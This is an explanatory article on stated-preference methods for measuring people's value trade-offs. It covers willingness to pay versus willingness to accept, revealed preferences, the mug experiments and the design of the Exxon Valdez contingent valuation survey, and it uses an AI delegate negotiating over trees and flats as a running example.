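# Measuring people's value trade-offs with stated-preference methods

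## What stated-preference methods measure

Stated-preference methods use surveys to estimate how much people value things that have no market price. Respondents answer questions about choices they might face, such as whether they would vote for a cleaner river if it added a given sum to their taxes. Researchers use the answers to estimate how much of one thing people would give up to have more of another. Economists developed many of these methods to value outdoor recreation and the natural environment for government decisions, and transport planners, health economists and market researchers also use them. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, put the number of studies at 7,500 or more by 2011. A newer possible use is to tell an AI delegate (an AI system that negotiates or decides on behalf of a person or group) which trade-offs the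 people it acts for would accept.

### Exchange rates between values

Suppose a developer wants to build flats on a wooded plot, and a woman who lives nearby cares about how many old trees survive and how many of the flats go to low-income families. One version of the plan keeps ten trees and includes six low-income flats. Another keeps seven trees and includes seven low-income flats. If she is indifferent between the two versions, her exchange rate is three trees for one low-income flat.

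An exchange rate between values is how much of one valued thing a person could give up for one unit of another without being worse off. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution. It is "marginal" because it holds only near the quantities at which researchers measured it. If only three trees were left on the plot, the same woman might refuse to lose more than one of them for another flat.

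A delegate bargaining for her needs this number because a ranking of housing above trees would not tell it whether to give up four trees for one more flat. At her rate of three trees per flat, it should not. The rate also shows which deals would benefit both sides. Suppose each tree kept costs the developer $10,000 in lost building space and each cheap flat costs $20,000 in lost revenue. The developer profits from any swap that fells more than two trees per extra flat, and she benefits from any swap that fells fewer than three, so felling five trees for two extra flats leaves both better off. A delegate that thought her rate was two would reject that deal. One that thought it was five would agree to lose four trees for one flat, leaving her worse off than with no deal.

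Asking about every pair of values is tedious when there are many, since ten values make 45 pairs. Economists usually avoid this by measuring each value in a common unit, nearly always money. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to get a good or an improvement. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take to give up a good or put up with a loss. If the woman would pay at most $60 for one more cheap flat and at most $20 to save one more tree, dividing $60 by $20 gives the rate of three trees per flat.

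Bishop and Boyle (2018), in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, write the definition of WTP as an equation:

v(P, Q₀, y) = v(P, Q₁, y − WTP)

Here v is the level of well-being a person can reach, given prices P, environmental quality Q and income y. On the left, quality stays at its old level Q₀ and the person keeps all their income. On the right, quality has improved to Q₁ and the person has paid for the improvement. WTP is the payment that makes the two sides equal. If a household with an income of $50,000 a year would be exactly as well off with a clean river and $49,940 as with a dirty river and its whole income, its WTP is $60.

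Willingness to pay and willingness to accept compensation each apply to both gains and losses, which makes four possible questions. *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists them: what a person would pay to secure a gain, what they would accept to forgo it, what they would accept to put up with a loss, and what they would pay to avoid it. The appropriate question depends on what the person is entitled to at the start, and the payment and compensation versions can produce very different numbers for the same change.

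### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists tend to distrust survey answers and, where they can, infer values from behaviour instead. Preferences inferred from behaviour are called revealed preferences, and those inferred from survey answers are called stated preferences. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, describes three ways to measure revealed preferences. In the travel-cost method, researchers use how far and how often people travel to a fishing site to estimate what a visit is worth, treating the cost of the journey as a price. In hedonic pricing, they compare the prices of houses that differ in, say, air quality, controlling statistically for other features such as the number of bedrooms. They can also add up what people spend to avoid a harm.

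All three depend on a link between the thing valued and something people buy. A wilderness that nobody visits has no such link. A person may be willing to give something up to preserve it without travelling there, owning a house nearby or buying equipment because of it. Carson calls this passive-use value; it is also called existence value, stewardship value or non-use value. The economist John Krutilla introduced the idea to economics in his 1967 paper "Conservation Reconsidered". Resources for the Future's *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017), from the research institute where Krutilla worked, credits the paper with a taxonomy of reasons for valuing nature, from practical uses to simple enjoyment of the fact that a unique landscape exists.

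Markets also reveal little about people's concern for future generations. Carson and Czajkowski, in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, note that economists often count bequest value, the wish to hand something on, as part of passive use. People not yet born cannot bid for anything, and someone alive today who wants them to inherit an intact forest cannot buy that. Donations and votes provide some evidence of such concerns, but it is poor. A person who cares a great deal may give nothing in the hope that others will pay, and Carson notes that Americans never vote on single issues of this kind at the national level and seldom at the state level.

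Counting only the losses revealed by people's behaviour can leave out very large sums. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Carson and colleagues surveyed Americans for the state government and estimated that the public would pay about $3 billion to prevent a similar spill. Jerry Hausman, a long-standing critic of such surveys, and two co-authors estimated the direct loss from cancelled recreation at about $4 million. The two figures cover different losses to different groups of people, and the larger one rests entirely on survey answers, so the comparison does not show that $3 billion is right.

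One of the main disputes is whether a doubtful number is better than none. According to the OECD, Hausman holds that no number is still better than one from a contingent valuation survey. Carson replies that leaving a value out of the analysis amounts to setting it at zero, while a flat prohibition treats it as limitless. Carson's point is hard for a negotiating delegate to avoid, because each time it accepts or refuses a deal over the trees and the flats, it applies some exchange rate, whether or not anybody has measured one.

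A second advantage of surveys is that they can cover conditions people have never experienced, which data on behaviour cannot. If a lake has always been dirty, there is no record of how people behave when it is clean, so researchers who want to value the clean lake have to describe it and ask people how much they would value it.

### Three survey methods and their history

In contingent valuation, researchers describe one change as a whole, explain how it would come about and how people would pay for it, and ask what it is worth. The question is often a yes-or-no vote at a stated cost that varies across respondents. The values are called "contingent" because they depend on the scenario described.

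Conjoint analysis is a family of methods for finding the weight people give to each feature of a product or policy. Respondents rate, rank or choose between whole packages of features. A car maker might have buyers rank cars that differ in price, size and fuel use, and infer from the rankings how much extra fuel use buyers would accept for more room.

A discrete-choice experiment is a survey in which people repeatedly choose between packages, usually two or three at a time, whose features (attributes) researchers vary by design. Respondents don't have to name a price. The OECD's *Discrete choice experiments* explains that researchers infer the values from the pattern of choices, and that they can calculate trade-offs between two non-monetary attributes as well as willingness to pay (WTP). An experiment could therefore estimate how many trees people value as much as one flat, without converting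 either to dollars.

Writers disagree on the labels. The OECD classes discrete-choice experiments as conjoint methods. Carson and Czajkowski would stop calling them "conjoint" because conjoint measurement came from psychology and rests on a different theory. They use "contingent valuation" for any survey-based valuation, including choice experiments. Johnston and colleagues follow the more common usage, reserving "contingent valuation" for changes valued as an indivisible whole and "choice experiment" for changes broken into attributes.

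Environmental stated-preference work began with proposals by Howard Bowen in 1943 and S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup in 1947. They suggested that where people cannot vote on a public good, a well-constructed survey of a representative sample might substitute for a vote. The idea became useful in the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States was building large dams. Planners could price the electricity, but they had no price for the recreation that a project created or destroyed. In his 1963 Harvard dissertation, Robert Davis used a bidding game to interview hunters and tourists about a wilderness area. If a respondent agreed to pay one amount, Davis tried a higher one, and if not, he tried a lower one, until the answer changed. Three years later, he and Jack Knetsch found that a survey and the travel-cost method gave similar values for outdoor recreation. By 1974, other economists had applied the approach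 to air visibility in the American Southwest, where much of the value was passive-use value.

Conjoint analysis developed separately. The psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published its measurement theory in 1964, and Paul Green and Vithala Rao introduced it to marketing in 1971. In 1966, the economist Kelvin Lancaster argued that people value goods for their characteristics. Daniel McFadden's work on choice models in the 1970s connected these ideas. McFadden treated the worth of an option to a person as the sum of two parts, one that depends on the option's measured attributes and one that the researcher cannot observe and treats as random. Under that assumption, researchers can use the share of people who choose an option to infer how much its attributes matter. Jordan Louviere and co-workers developed the discrete-choice experiment in the early 1980s for transport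 and market research, and environmental economists adopted it in the 1990s.

The *Exxon Valdez* case made contingent valuation, until then a specialist technique, a subject of public dispute. Exxon sponsored research that found the method unreliable. The US government responded by convening a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In 1993 the panel concluded that well-conducted studies could at least serve as a starting point for assessing damages in court.

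### Reliability and validity

No one can directly check the values these methods produce. True willingness to pay (WTP) is the payment that would leave a person exactly indifferent, and Bishop and Boyle call indifference an unobservable state of mind. They compare the problem to measuring intelligence or racial prejudice, where researchers also have only test scores and questionnaire answers. Researchers also disagree about whether surveys uncover preferences that people already hold or help to form them. Banzhaf (2016), in *Constructing markets*, describes survey economists as uneasily aware that they were constructing their observations.

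Researchers can look for signs of error. Bishop and Boyle split the gap between an estimate and the true value into two parts. One is random variation in who ends up in the sample, which averages out to zero over many samples and shrinks as the sample grows. The other is bias from the method itself, for instance from a question that encourages people to exaggerate. This bias need not average out, and a larger sample does not remove it.

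Bias changes an exchange rate only if it affects one value proportionally more than the other. If the woman doubles both her values, from $60 and $20 to $120 and $40, the rate is still three trees per flat. If she doubles the flat's value but reports the tree's honestly, the rate becomes six trees per flat.

Bishop and Boyle illustrate the two standards with an archer. Reliability is whether the arrows land close together, and validity is whether they land around the bull's eye.

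**Reliability** means getting the same answer again, so the usual check is to run a survey twice. According to a review that the OECD cites, the correlation between individuals' stated WTP on the two occasions is generally between 0.5 and 0.9. When researchers gave the *Exxon Valdez* questionnaire to a new sample two years later, the statistical relationship between respondents' characteristics and their WTP was almost identical. The OECD takes this as evidence that the method is reliable, which seems fair for the population as a whole. A correlation of 0.5 is less reassuring for a delegate acting for one person, because the first answer then accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the second. People may also repeat answers they remember if the interval between surveys is short, and their circumstances may have changed if it is long. A Spanish survey on the effects of an oil spill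 produced a lower value in 2009 than in 2006, which the researchers attributed to the recession.

**Construct validity** means that answers match the predictions of theory. For example, fewer people should say yes as the cost rises, and this almost always happens in contingent valuation studies. A failed test is harder to interpret because the theory may be wrong. When surveys showed WTP for the environment rising more slowly than income, critics objected that it should rise faster because the environment is a luxury good. Nicholas Flores and Carson replied in 1997 that "luxury" describes how the quantity people buy responds to income. Survey respondents instead value a fixed quantity, and under most plausible assumptions the amount they would pay responds to income much less.

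Researchers can also compare a survey with a revealed-preference estimate for the same good. Carson and three colleagues collected 616 such comparisons from 83 studies and found that the survey value was on average 0.89 times the revealed-preference value. This is only partly reassuring, because both estimates could be wrong in the same direction. Carson also concedes that published ratios cluster either near one or at very high values, so anyone can pick results to support a position. Researchers cannot make this comparison for passive-use values, which have no revealed-preference estimates.

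**Criterion validity** means that answers match real behaviour, usually a cash payment or a binding vote, which researchers accept as a stand-in for the true value. In 1979 Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein asked some goose hunters how much they would accept for their hunting permits and made others cash offers. The stated selling prices were about 60 per cent too high. Real payments may also be a poor criterion, because when the payment is a voluntary gift towards a public good, people who value the good can give less and let others pay. Johnston and colleagues observe that where a trustworthy criterion exists, a survey may be unnecessary. Most of the direct evidence on whether answers match behaviour therefore comes from goods such as hunting permits, and anyone who uses a survey to value a distant wilderness has to assume that this evidence applies there too.

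## Choosing whether to ask about paying or about being compensated

Before writing a valuation question, a survey designer has to decide whether respondents start with the good or without it. The question measures willingness to pay (WTP) if they start without it, and willingness to accept compensation (WTA) if they start with it. For example, the designer could tell the woman who lives beside the wooded plot that the developer has permission to fell a tree there, and ask what she would pay to save it. Or the designer could tell her that the law protects the same tree, and ask how much she would take to let it be felled.

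WTA has an equation much like the one for WTP:

v(P, Q₀, y + WTA) = v(P, Q₁, y)

Willingness to accept (WTA) is the compensation that would leave a person as well off after the environment declines from Q₁ to Q₀ as they were with Q₁ and their ordinary income. It therefore holds people at the level of well-being they have with the good, while willingness to pay (WTP) holds them at the lower level they have without it.

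### What standard theory predicts

Economists long assumed that the choice hardly mattered. *Gain and Loss Domains and the Choice of Welfare Measure* (Knetsch, Riyanto and Zong, 2012) quotes a 1941 statement that the two results would normally be so close that either would do. On this view, the answers differ only through an income effect, because people pay out of a limited income while compensation adds to it. The effect is tiny when the sum is small next to income. Suppose a household's well-being is its income multiplied by the quality of the river. If it earns $50,000 a year and would pay up to $60 for a clean river, it would need $60.07 in compensation to go without one.

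Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that the gap also depends on how well other things can replace the good. If the woman can buy and plant an identical tree for $20, she will pay no more than $20 to save the old one and needs no more than $20 to let it go.

At the other extreme, nothing can replace the good. A person might need $10,000 of income to enjoy each point of environmental quality, so that their well-being depends on whichever is scarcer. With $50,000 and four points of quality, $10,000 of the income does nothing for them, and they would pay up to that amount to reach five points. If they start with five points and lose one, no amount of money makes up for it. Their WTP is $10,000 and their WTA is infinite, even though their preferences are consistent.

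Two experiments support this account. Adamowicz, Bhardwaj and Macnab (1993), in *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found that the gap narrowed when a substitute was available. Shogren, Shin and colleagues (1994), in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found that WTP and WTA converged for sweets and coffee mugs, which have close substitutes, but not for a reduction in health risk.

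Substitution explains large gaps less well when the sums are small. Economists measure how easily one thing replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when replacement is impossible and one in the example of income multiplied by river quality. In a standard model that holds this elasticity constant, it would have to be as low as about 0.0025 for the household that would pay $60 to demand even $120. The household would then have to consider the river almost irreplaceable while valuing it at only $60.

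### The mug experiments

A coffee mug is cheap and easy to replace, so income and substitution effects should be negligible. The main experiment in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) began with 44 Cornell students trading tokens. The experimenters told each student how much cash a token would bring them, and the students marked on a list the prices at which they would buy or sell. They made 33 trades over three rounds, the number predicted, which suggests they understood the rules.

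The experimenters then gave every other student a mug that cost $6 in the university bookstore. Since the seating decided who got one, owners and non-owners should have valued mugs about equally, and about 11 of the 22 mugs should have been sold. The students traded in four rounds under the same rules, and the experimenters carried out the trades from one round chosen at random. The lowest price the median owner would accept was $5.25 in every round. The most the median non-owner would pay was $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 in the others. Students made four trades in the first round, one in the second, and two in each of the last two.

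Some readers of early drafts suspected that students were misstating their values to influence the market price, so the researchers ran another experiment in which they drew the price at random. The median values were $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers.

To rule out income effects, the researchers added a group of "choosers", who owned no mug and chose at each price between receiving a mug and receiving the cash. Choosers and sellers had the same options, since both would go home with either a mug or money. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Most of the gap between sellers and buyers therefore came from reluctance to give up the mug, and little from reluctance to spend money. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the price tags left on, the medians were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers. The gap between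 choosers and buyers had widened, but sellers' values were still well above both.

Thaler had named this increase in value with ownership the endowment effect in 1980. Kahneman and colleagues attributed it to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In the usual model, losses count λ times as much as gains. If a mug is worth G dollars to someone choosing between it and cash, an owner needs λG to make up for losing it, and a buyer will pay only G/λ, because the money spent is also a loss. With G at $3.50 and λ at 1.5, the owner demands $5.25 and the buyer offers $2.33.

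Asking people to trade one good directly for another does not avoid the problem. In an experiment that Knetsch published in 1989, students in one class received a mug and could swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate, while students in another received the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. In the first class, 89 per cent kept the mug, while in the second, 10 per cent swapped their chocolate for one. In a third class, where students simply chose between the two, 56 per cent took the mug. Answers to a survey that asks how many trees a person would give up for a flat can likewise depend on which good the person starts with.

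### Whether the gap is a misunderstanding

Many of these experiments rely on an unfamiliar pricing rule named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. An owner states the lowest price they would accept for a mug, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at or above the stated price, the owner sells at the drawn price. Otherwise the owner keeps the mug. Overstating cannot raise the sale price and may prevent a sale the owner would have liked. But someone who mistakes the procedure for haggling will ask high as a seller and offer low as a buyer, which looks just like an endowment effect.

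In *The Willingness to Pay/Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) tried to remove all these sources of confusion at once. They modified the pricing rule, trained participants at length before asking for values, and combined the precautions that earlier experimenters had taken separately, such as anonymity and practice rounds. Under these conditions, WTA for mugs was not significantly higher than WTP. They concluded that the evidence did not yet support interpreting the gap as an endowment effect.

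Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) reassessed that study and pointed to data from it that Plott and Zeiler had not published. The participants had also priced lottery tickets under the same procedures, and the gap for lotteries was significant and persistent. New experiments by Isoni and co-workers reproduced both results, with no gap for mugs and a gap for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler (2011) replied that they had used the lotteries only as practice for pricing the mugs, and that their point was that procedures could make the gap for ordinary goods appear or disappear.

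Even the mug result may not be robust. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) failed to replicate it in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*. Knetsch and colleagues accept that the gap vanished in some experiments, but argue that the procedures had unintentionally changed what participants treated as their starting point, so that owners no longer experienced a sale as a loss.

Confusion probably enlarges the gap, but the lottery results make it unlikely to be the whole explanation. Survey designers should expect a gap whatever the cause, because their respondents get far less training than laboratory participants. If respondents misunderstand the task, clearer questions should bring the two values together. But if people really do mind losing a thing more than they would enjoy gaining it, making the two values agree would misreport what they want.

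### How large the gap is and what shrinks it

*A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) gives the most recent figures for all types of goods. On average, WTA was 3.28 times WTP overall, 6.23 times for environmental goods, and 5.09 times for health and safety. An earlier review by Horowitz and McConnell (2002) found a mean ratio of 6.7 and a median of just over 2.5, so a minority of very large ratios pulled the mean up.

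The gap is smaller for health care. Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues (2020), in *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services*, found 13 papers that reported both what people would pay and what compensation they would demand. The ratio of compensation to payment averaged 1.73 across 15 estimates based on mean answers, with a median of 1.31. Ratios in individual papers ranged from 0.60, meaning that people demanded less than they would pay, to 4.01. These averages depend partly on how analysts handle answers of zero. About one in eight of the respondents whose data the researchers obtained said they would pay nothing, and most of those people still wanted compensation. Their ratio is infinite, so an analyst who works with individual ratios has to drop them or replace their zeros with small positive numbers. The researchers could not tell which zeros were protests and which meant that the respondent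 did not value the care.

Tunçel and Hammitt found that the gap between what people would pay and what they would accept as compensation was smaller for ordinary private goods than for public goods and other goods without a market. The gap was also smaller in studies that used students, in studies whose rules rewarded honest answers, and where people had experience valuing the good, in real markets or through repeated trials. More recent studies found smaller gaps, and changes in method explained only part of the decline. Hypothetical questions and weak survey methods alone did not account for the gap.

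Individual experiments give mixed evidence on whether experience narrows the gap between WTA and WTP. Kahneman and colleagues reported that repeated trading did not systematically reduce it. In one of their mug experiments, however, the ratio of sellers' to buyers' median values fell from 3.8 to 1.8 over five markets, though the students still made fewer than half the predicted trades. They also describe a 1987 experiment by Brookshire and Coursey on planting trees in a park. The ratio of mean WTA to mean WTP was 77 in the first hypothetical survey answers, 6.1 in the first laboratory auction that could lead to real payments, and 5.6 in the last. Most of the drop came with the introduction of real stakes, and further practice made little difference.

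When the gap between WTA and WTP varies by type of good, it can badly distort an exchange rate. The woman's WTP of $60 for a flat and $20 for a tree gave a rate of three trees per flat. But giving up a tree is a loss, so the relevant amount is the compensation she would need for it. If her WTA for a tree is 6.23 times her WTP, she would need about $125, which makes one more flat worth less than half a tree to her.

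### Why no multiplier works for one person

Asking about willingness to pay (WTP) is easier than asking about willingness to accept (WTA), so researchers could ask only about WTP and multiply the answer by the average ratio of WTA to WTP. This works for an individual only if people who would pay more for something also demand more to give it up. Most researchers never checked whether this is true, because they asked one group to buy and another to sell.

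In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) asked the same people both questions. They ran representative surveys of 4,000 US adults and paid them according to some of their choices. In a typical question, participants owned a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying about $10 or nothing. For each sum in a rising list, they chose whether to keep the ticket or sell it, and the row where they switched gave their WTA. At another point in the survey, they received money and went through a similar list as buyers. The researchers trained participants extensively and asked questions to check their understanding.

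On average, participants wanted 90 per cent of a ticket's expected value to sell it (WTA) and would pay 68 per cent to buy it (WTP). This is the usual gap, but participants varied widely. WTA was higher than WTP for 58 per cent of them, the two were equal for 12 per cent, and the remaining 30 per cent would pay more for the ticket than they demanded to give it up. The multiplier between WTA and WTP also depends on how it is calculated. Average WTA divided by average WTP is 1.3, while the ratios of individual participants have a mean of 2.07 and a median of 1.18.

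The correlation between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) was about −0.1. Random error in the answers cannot explain this, because participants gave consistent values when they priced two different tickets both as buyers or both as sellers, and the result held after a statistical correction for error.

If the ratio of WTA to WTP were constant, however large, an analyst could correct for it by multiplying everyone's WTP by that ratio. Suppose one person would pay $2 for a ticket with an expected value of $5 and another would pay $4. With a constant ratio of 1.3, their selling prices would be $2.60 and $5.20. With a correlation near zero, the best guess for both is the overall average of $4.50. In these data WTP accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in WTA, so an analyst who wants to know a person's selling price has to ask for it directly.

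An average ratio may still be useful for converting a population's average WTP into an average willingness to accept (WTA). However, it cannot identify which members of a group would be hurt most by a loss, because the people who would pay the most for the good are not necessarily those who would demand the most to give it up.

The correlation was somewhat higher in some groups, at 0.16 among students at the University of Pittsburgh and 0.32 among participants with the top 5 per cent of scores on a short intelligence test. Five earlier experiments with 790 participants gave 0.13. Even at 0.32, WTP accounts for only a tenth of the variation in WTA. We don't know whether the correlation is also this weak for forests or vaccines. People probably differ more in how much they care about old trees than in how they feel about a $10 gamble, and someone who loves trees might well both pay more to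 save one and demand more compensation for losing it. That would raise the correlation, but this explanation is a guess.

Chapman and colleagues also found little support for loss aversion as the explanation of the gap. They measured loss aversion separately, using gambles that mixed gains with losses. If it explained the gap, people who were more averse to losses in those gambles would have had larger gaps between WTA and WTP, but in the general population they did not. The question remains open, because two of the same researchers, Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva, had found the expected link in a 2019 study of students at an elite American university, and a separate team found it in a sample of Germans who priced a physical object.

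An alternative explanation that fits their results is that uncertainty makes people cautious. A person who thinks a tree is worth somewhere between $20 and $125 to them may refuse to pay more than $20, in case it is worth little, and refuse to sell for less than $125, in case it is worth a lot. If so, the gap partly measures how unsure people are of their own values, which would also help explain why it shrinks with experience.

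### Which measure fits which change

A lottery ticket's expected value can be calculated, so it provides a benchmark for both WTP and WTA. Yechiam, Ashby and Pachur (2016), in *Who's biased?*, combined 35 articles on lottery prices and found that sellers' prices were closer to expected value than buyers' prices were. Economists often treat WTP as the sounder measure and a high WTA as an exaggeration, and this finding counts against that view, though not decisively. A seller who dislikes both risk and losses may set a price near the expected value because the two tendencies cancel out.

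Knetsch and colleagues argue that the right question depends on the reference state, meaning the state of affairs people regard as normal. A new recreation centre improves on what a neighbourhood is used to, so the designer should ask what residents would pay for it. If an oil spill takes away the clean beach they are used to, the designer should instead ask what compensation they would need.

They also claim, less obviously, that cleaning up the spill calls for a WTA question. People compare the cleaned-up beach with the clean beach they had before the spill, so they experience the clean-up as the reversal of a loss rather than as an improvement on the dirty beach. The right value is therefore the compensation they would need to go without the clean-up. By the same logic, if people stand to lose something they regard as a windfall, the designer should ask what they would pay to keep it.

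Most surveys ask about WTP in all these cases. Knetsch and colleagues quote US Environmental Protection Agency guidance that gives the practical reason that WTP is often easier to measure. If the gap reflects real preferences, this practice undervalues losses and repairs. They suggest that it may have changed the conclusion of a well-known analysis of air pollution in Los Angeles, in which the costs of control appeared to outweigh the benefits.

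WTA questions do cause problems, however. In a 1987 survey about pesticides, people demanded nearly nine times as much to accept a small extra risk of injury as they would pay for an equal reduction. That figure covers only the quarter of respondents who were willing to accept more risk in return for some price cut. Some people may also think it illegitimate to sell a public good and name a huge sum to express their refusal. Recording that sum as the value they place on the good would be a mistake.

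Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, doubts that choosing a measure can settle the hardest cases. Cost-benefit analysis rests on a compensation test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes Kaldor's version if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, and it passes Hicks's version if the losers could not profitably pay the winners to give it up. A large gap between WTP and WTA makes the two versions more likely to give different results.

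Comparing what one side would pay with what the other would accept can favour whichever outcome is already in place. Suppose the neighbours would pay $50 to save a tree but would need $150 to accept its loss, and a family would pay $100 for the flat that would replace it but would need $200 to give the flat up. If the tree is protected, it should stay, because the $100 the family would pay is less than the $150 the neighbours would need. If the flat already has approval, the tree should go, because the neighbours would pay only $50 and the family would need $200.

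Hammitt argues that when the same people receive a policy's benefits and bear its costs, they either prefer the policy or they do not, whichever valuation question is asked. When one group gains and another loses, the issue is whether the gains justify the harm. He argues for addressing that issue openly because a technical debate over willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept compensation (WTA) obscures it.

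The two positions differ on who decides what people are entitled to. For Knetsch and his colleagues, the reference state is what people regard as normal, which researchers can investigate. But the neighbours may regard the standing wood as normal while the developer regards the right to build as normal, and neither is mistaken about their own expectations. Asking the neighbours for their WTP assumes that they have no claim to the trees, while asking for their WTA assumes that they do. The questionnaire should state that assumption, and those who commission the survey should be able to defend it. If an AI delegate may have to give up trees in one deal and gain them in another, the survey needs to ask both questions of each person the delegate represents.

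## Asking for a value directly with contingent valuation

Six researchers ran what is probably the best-known contingent valuation survey for the State of Alaska after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and they documented each step. *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992) divides such a survey into three parts: a scenario that describes the change, the valuation question, and questions about the respondents.

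### Describing the change and who would deliver it

The Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Since the American public held the rights to the damaged coast, Carson and colleagues considered willingness to accept compensation (WTA) the correct measure of the loss. They knew that willingness to pay (WTP) would understate the loss, but they asked about it because respondents tend to find compensation questions implausible.

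Interviewers asked about a future spill instead of the one that had already happened, because people find it hard to imagine themselves back on the day before an accident and say what they would have paid to stop it. They described a spill that would almost certainly happen within ten years if nobody acted and would do the same damage as the earlier one.

Respondents need to know the current situation, what would change and how. Johnston and colleagues advise designers to use measurable quantities instead of words such as "high" and "low", and to check that people both understand and believe the description. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) reproduces parts of the Alaska script. Interviewers said that 22,600 dead birds had been found, that the true toll was between 75,000 and 150,000, and that the populations would recover within three to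 five years. They added that no species was in danger of extinction, because focus groups had shown that people cared about this. To prevent another spill, two large Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound and contain any oil that escaped.

When the evidence supported more than one option, the team chose the one likely to produce a lower value. For example, they used low estimates of the damage and showed no photographs of oiled birds.

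### Choosing how people would pay

The payment vehicle is the way people would pay, such as a tax, a utility bill or higher prices. Johnston and colleagues recommend a vehicle that is realistic, familiar and compulsory for everyone, but few meet all three conditions. For instance, many people pay no income tax, and anyone can pay less sales tax by buying less.

The Alaska team tested two ways for households to pay, a tax and higher oil prices, in pilot surveys. Both seemed plausible to respondents, but Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had made petrol prices unstable, and worries about this might have affected the answers. The team therefore chose a special federal tax on households, alongside a tax on the oil companies. Households would pay once, because people in the focus groups doubted that they would keep up a yearly payment for more than three or four years. A single payment also strains a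 household's budget more, which tends to lower the value people state.

Two values can be turned into an exchange rate only if their payment terms match. If one survey found that people would pay $60 a year for a cheap flat and another found that they would pay $20 once to save a tree, dividing $60 by $20 would not show how many trees people value as much as one flat.

### Choosing the question format

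The simplest format is an open-ended question about the most a person would pay. A panel appointed by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to judge contingent valuation advised against this format in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993). The panel argued that people almost never have to put a price on a public good, so trivial details of the scenario are likely to sway their answers. It also argued that people can name a huge sum to make a point, since they don't have to pay it.

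A payment card lists amounts to choose from, but their range can influence the choice. In a bidding game like the one Robert Davis used in 1963, the first amount can influence the rest of the answers.

The fourth format is a single yes-or-no vote, in which the researcher asks whether the respondent would vote for the programme if it cost their household, say, $60. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) traces how this became the preferred format. Bishop and Heberlein introduced yes-or-no questions in 1979, Hanemann connected the answers to economic theory in 1984, and Mitchell and Carson described the advantages of framing the question as a referendum in 1989. The NOAA panel endorsed the referendum in 1993, partly because voters already know how one works. Theorists later worked out when a voter does best by answering truthfully, which is the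 main reason Johnston and colleagues prefer the single vote for public goods.

The disadvantage is that researchers learn very little from each vote. For example, the woman who lives beside the wooded plot would pay at most $60 for one more cheap flat and $20 to save one more tree. If a survey asks her about a flat at $40, she votes yes, and the researcher learns only that it is worth at least $40 to her. If she then votes no to saving a tree at $25, the researcher can infer that a flat is worth more than 1.6 trees to her, but not how many more. If the tree costs $15 instead, she votes yes to both, and the researcher can set neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many trees a flat is worth to her. Researchers can use single votes to estimate how values are spread across a population, but an AI delegate acting for one person would learn almost nothing from them.

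Researchers can learn more about each person's value by asking a second question, with a higher cost after a yes and a lower cost after a no. This is called a double-bounded question. If the woman accepts $40 and refuses $80, her value lies between the two. But the first question may affect how people answer the second. Someone who accepted $40 may refuse $80 because they think the government would waste the extra money, while someone who refused $40 may suspect that a $20 version would be a worse programme. The Alaska team asked a second question and accepted that it would bias their estimate downwards.

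### Assigning the costs and testing the questionnaire

Researchers assign the costs at random, so people who see a low cost and people who see a high one differ only by chance. The Alaska team used four versions of the questionnaire, with costs of $10, $30, $60 and $120. They chose these amounts based on pilot data.

*Referendum contingent valuation estimates* showed that the random assignment of costs to respondents can by itself change the estimated value. Splitting the sample also makes the estimate for each group less precise. A simple random sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about three percentage points on one yes-or-no question, but with 250 people at each of four costs, the margin at each cost is about six.

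Johnston and colleagues recommend pretesting with at least four to six focus groups for most studies, and a pilot survey where feasible. The Alaska team spent 18 months on pretesting and ran six focus groups, a series of trial interviews and four pilot surveys of 720 people in all. The NOAA panel, however, saw no systematic evidence that focus groups were essential. It also warned that many people answer survey questions without apparent difficulty even when they do not understand them well.

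For the main survey, the team drew a random sample of homes from across the United States and interviewed one randomly chosen person in each. They completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75 per cent. By chance, the sample included no Alaskan households, so the answers almost entirely reflect passive-use value. The interviews lasted about 40 minutes, nearly half of which was spent describing the spill and the escort ships. Just before the vote, interviewers read out reasons why some people vote against the programme, such as having more important uses for the money, so that respondents would feel free to vote no.

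### Asking why and handling protests

After the vote, interviewers ask people why they voted as they did. Some people care about the outcome but vote no because they object to how the question is set up, which researchers call a protest answer. In the Alaska survey, about 18 per cent of respondents said without prompting that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for the ships.

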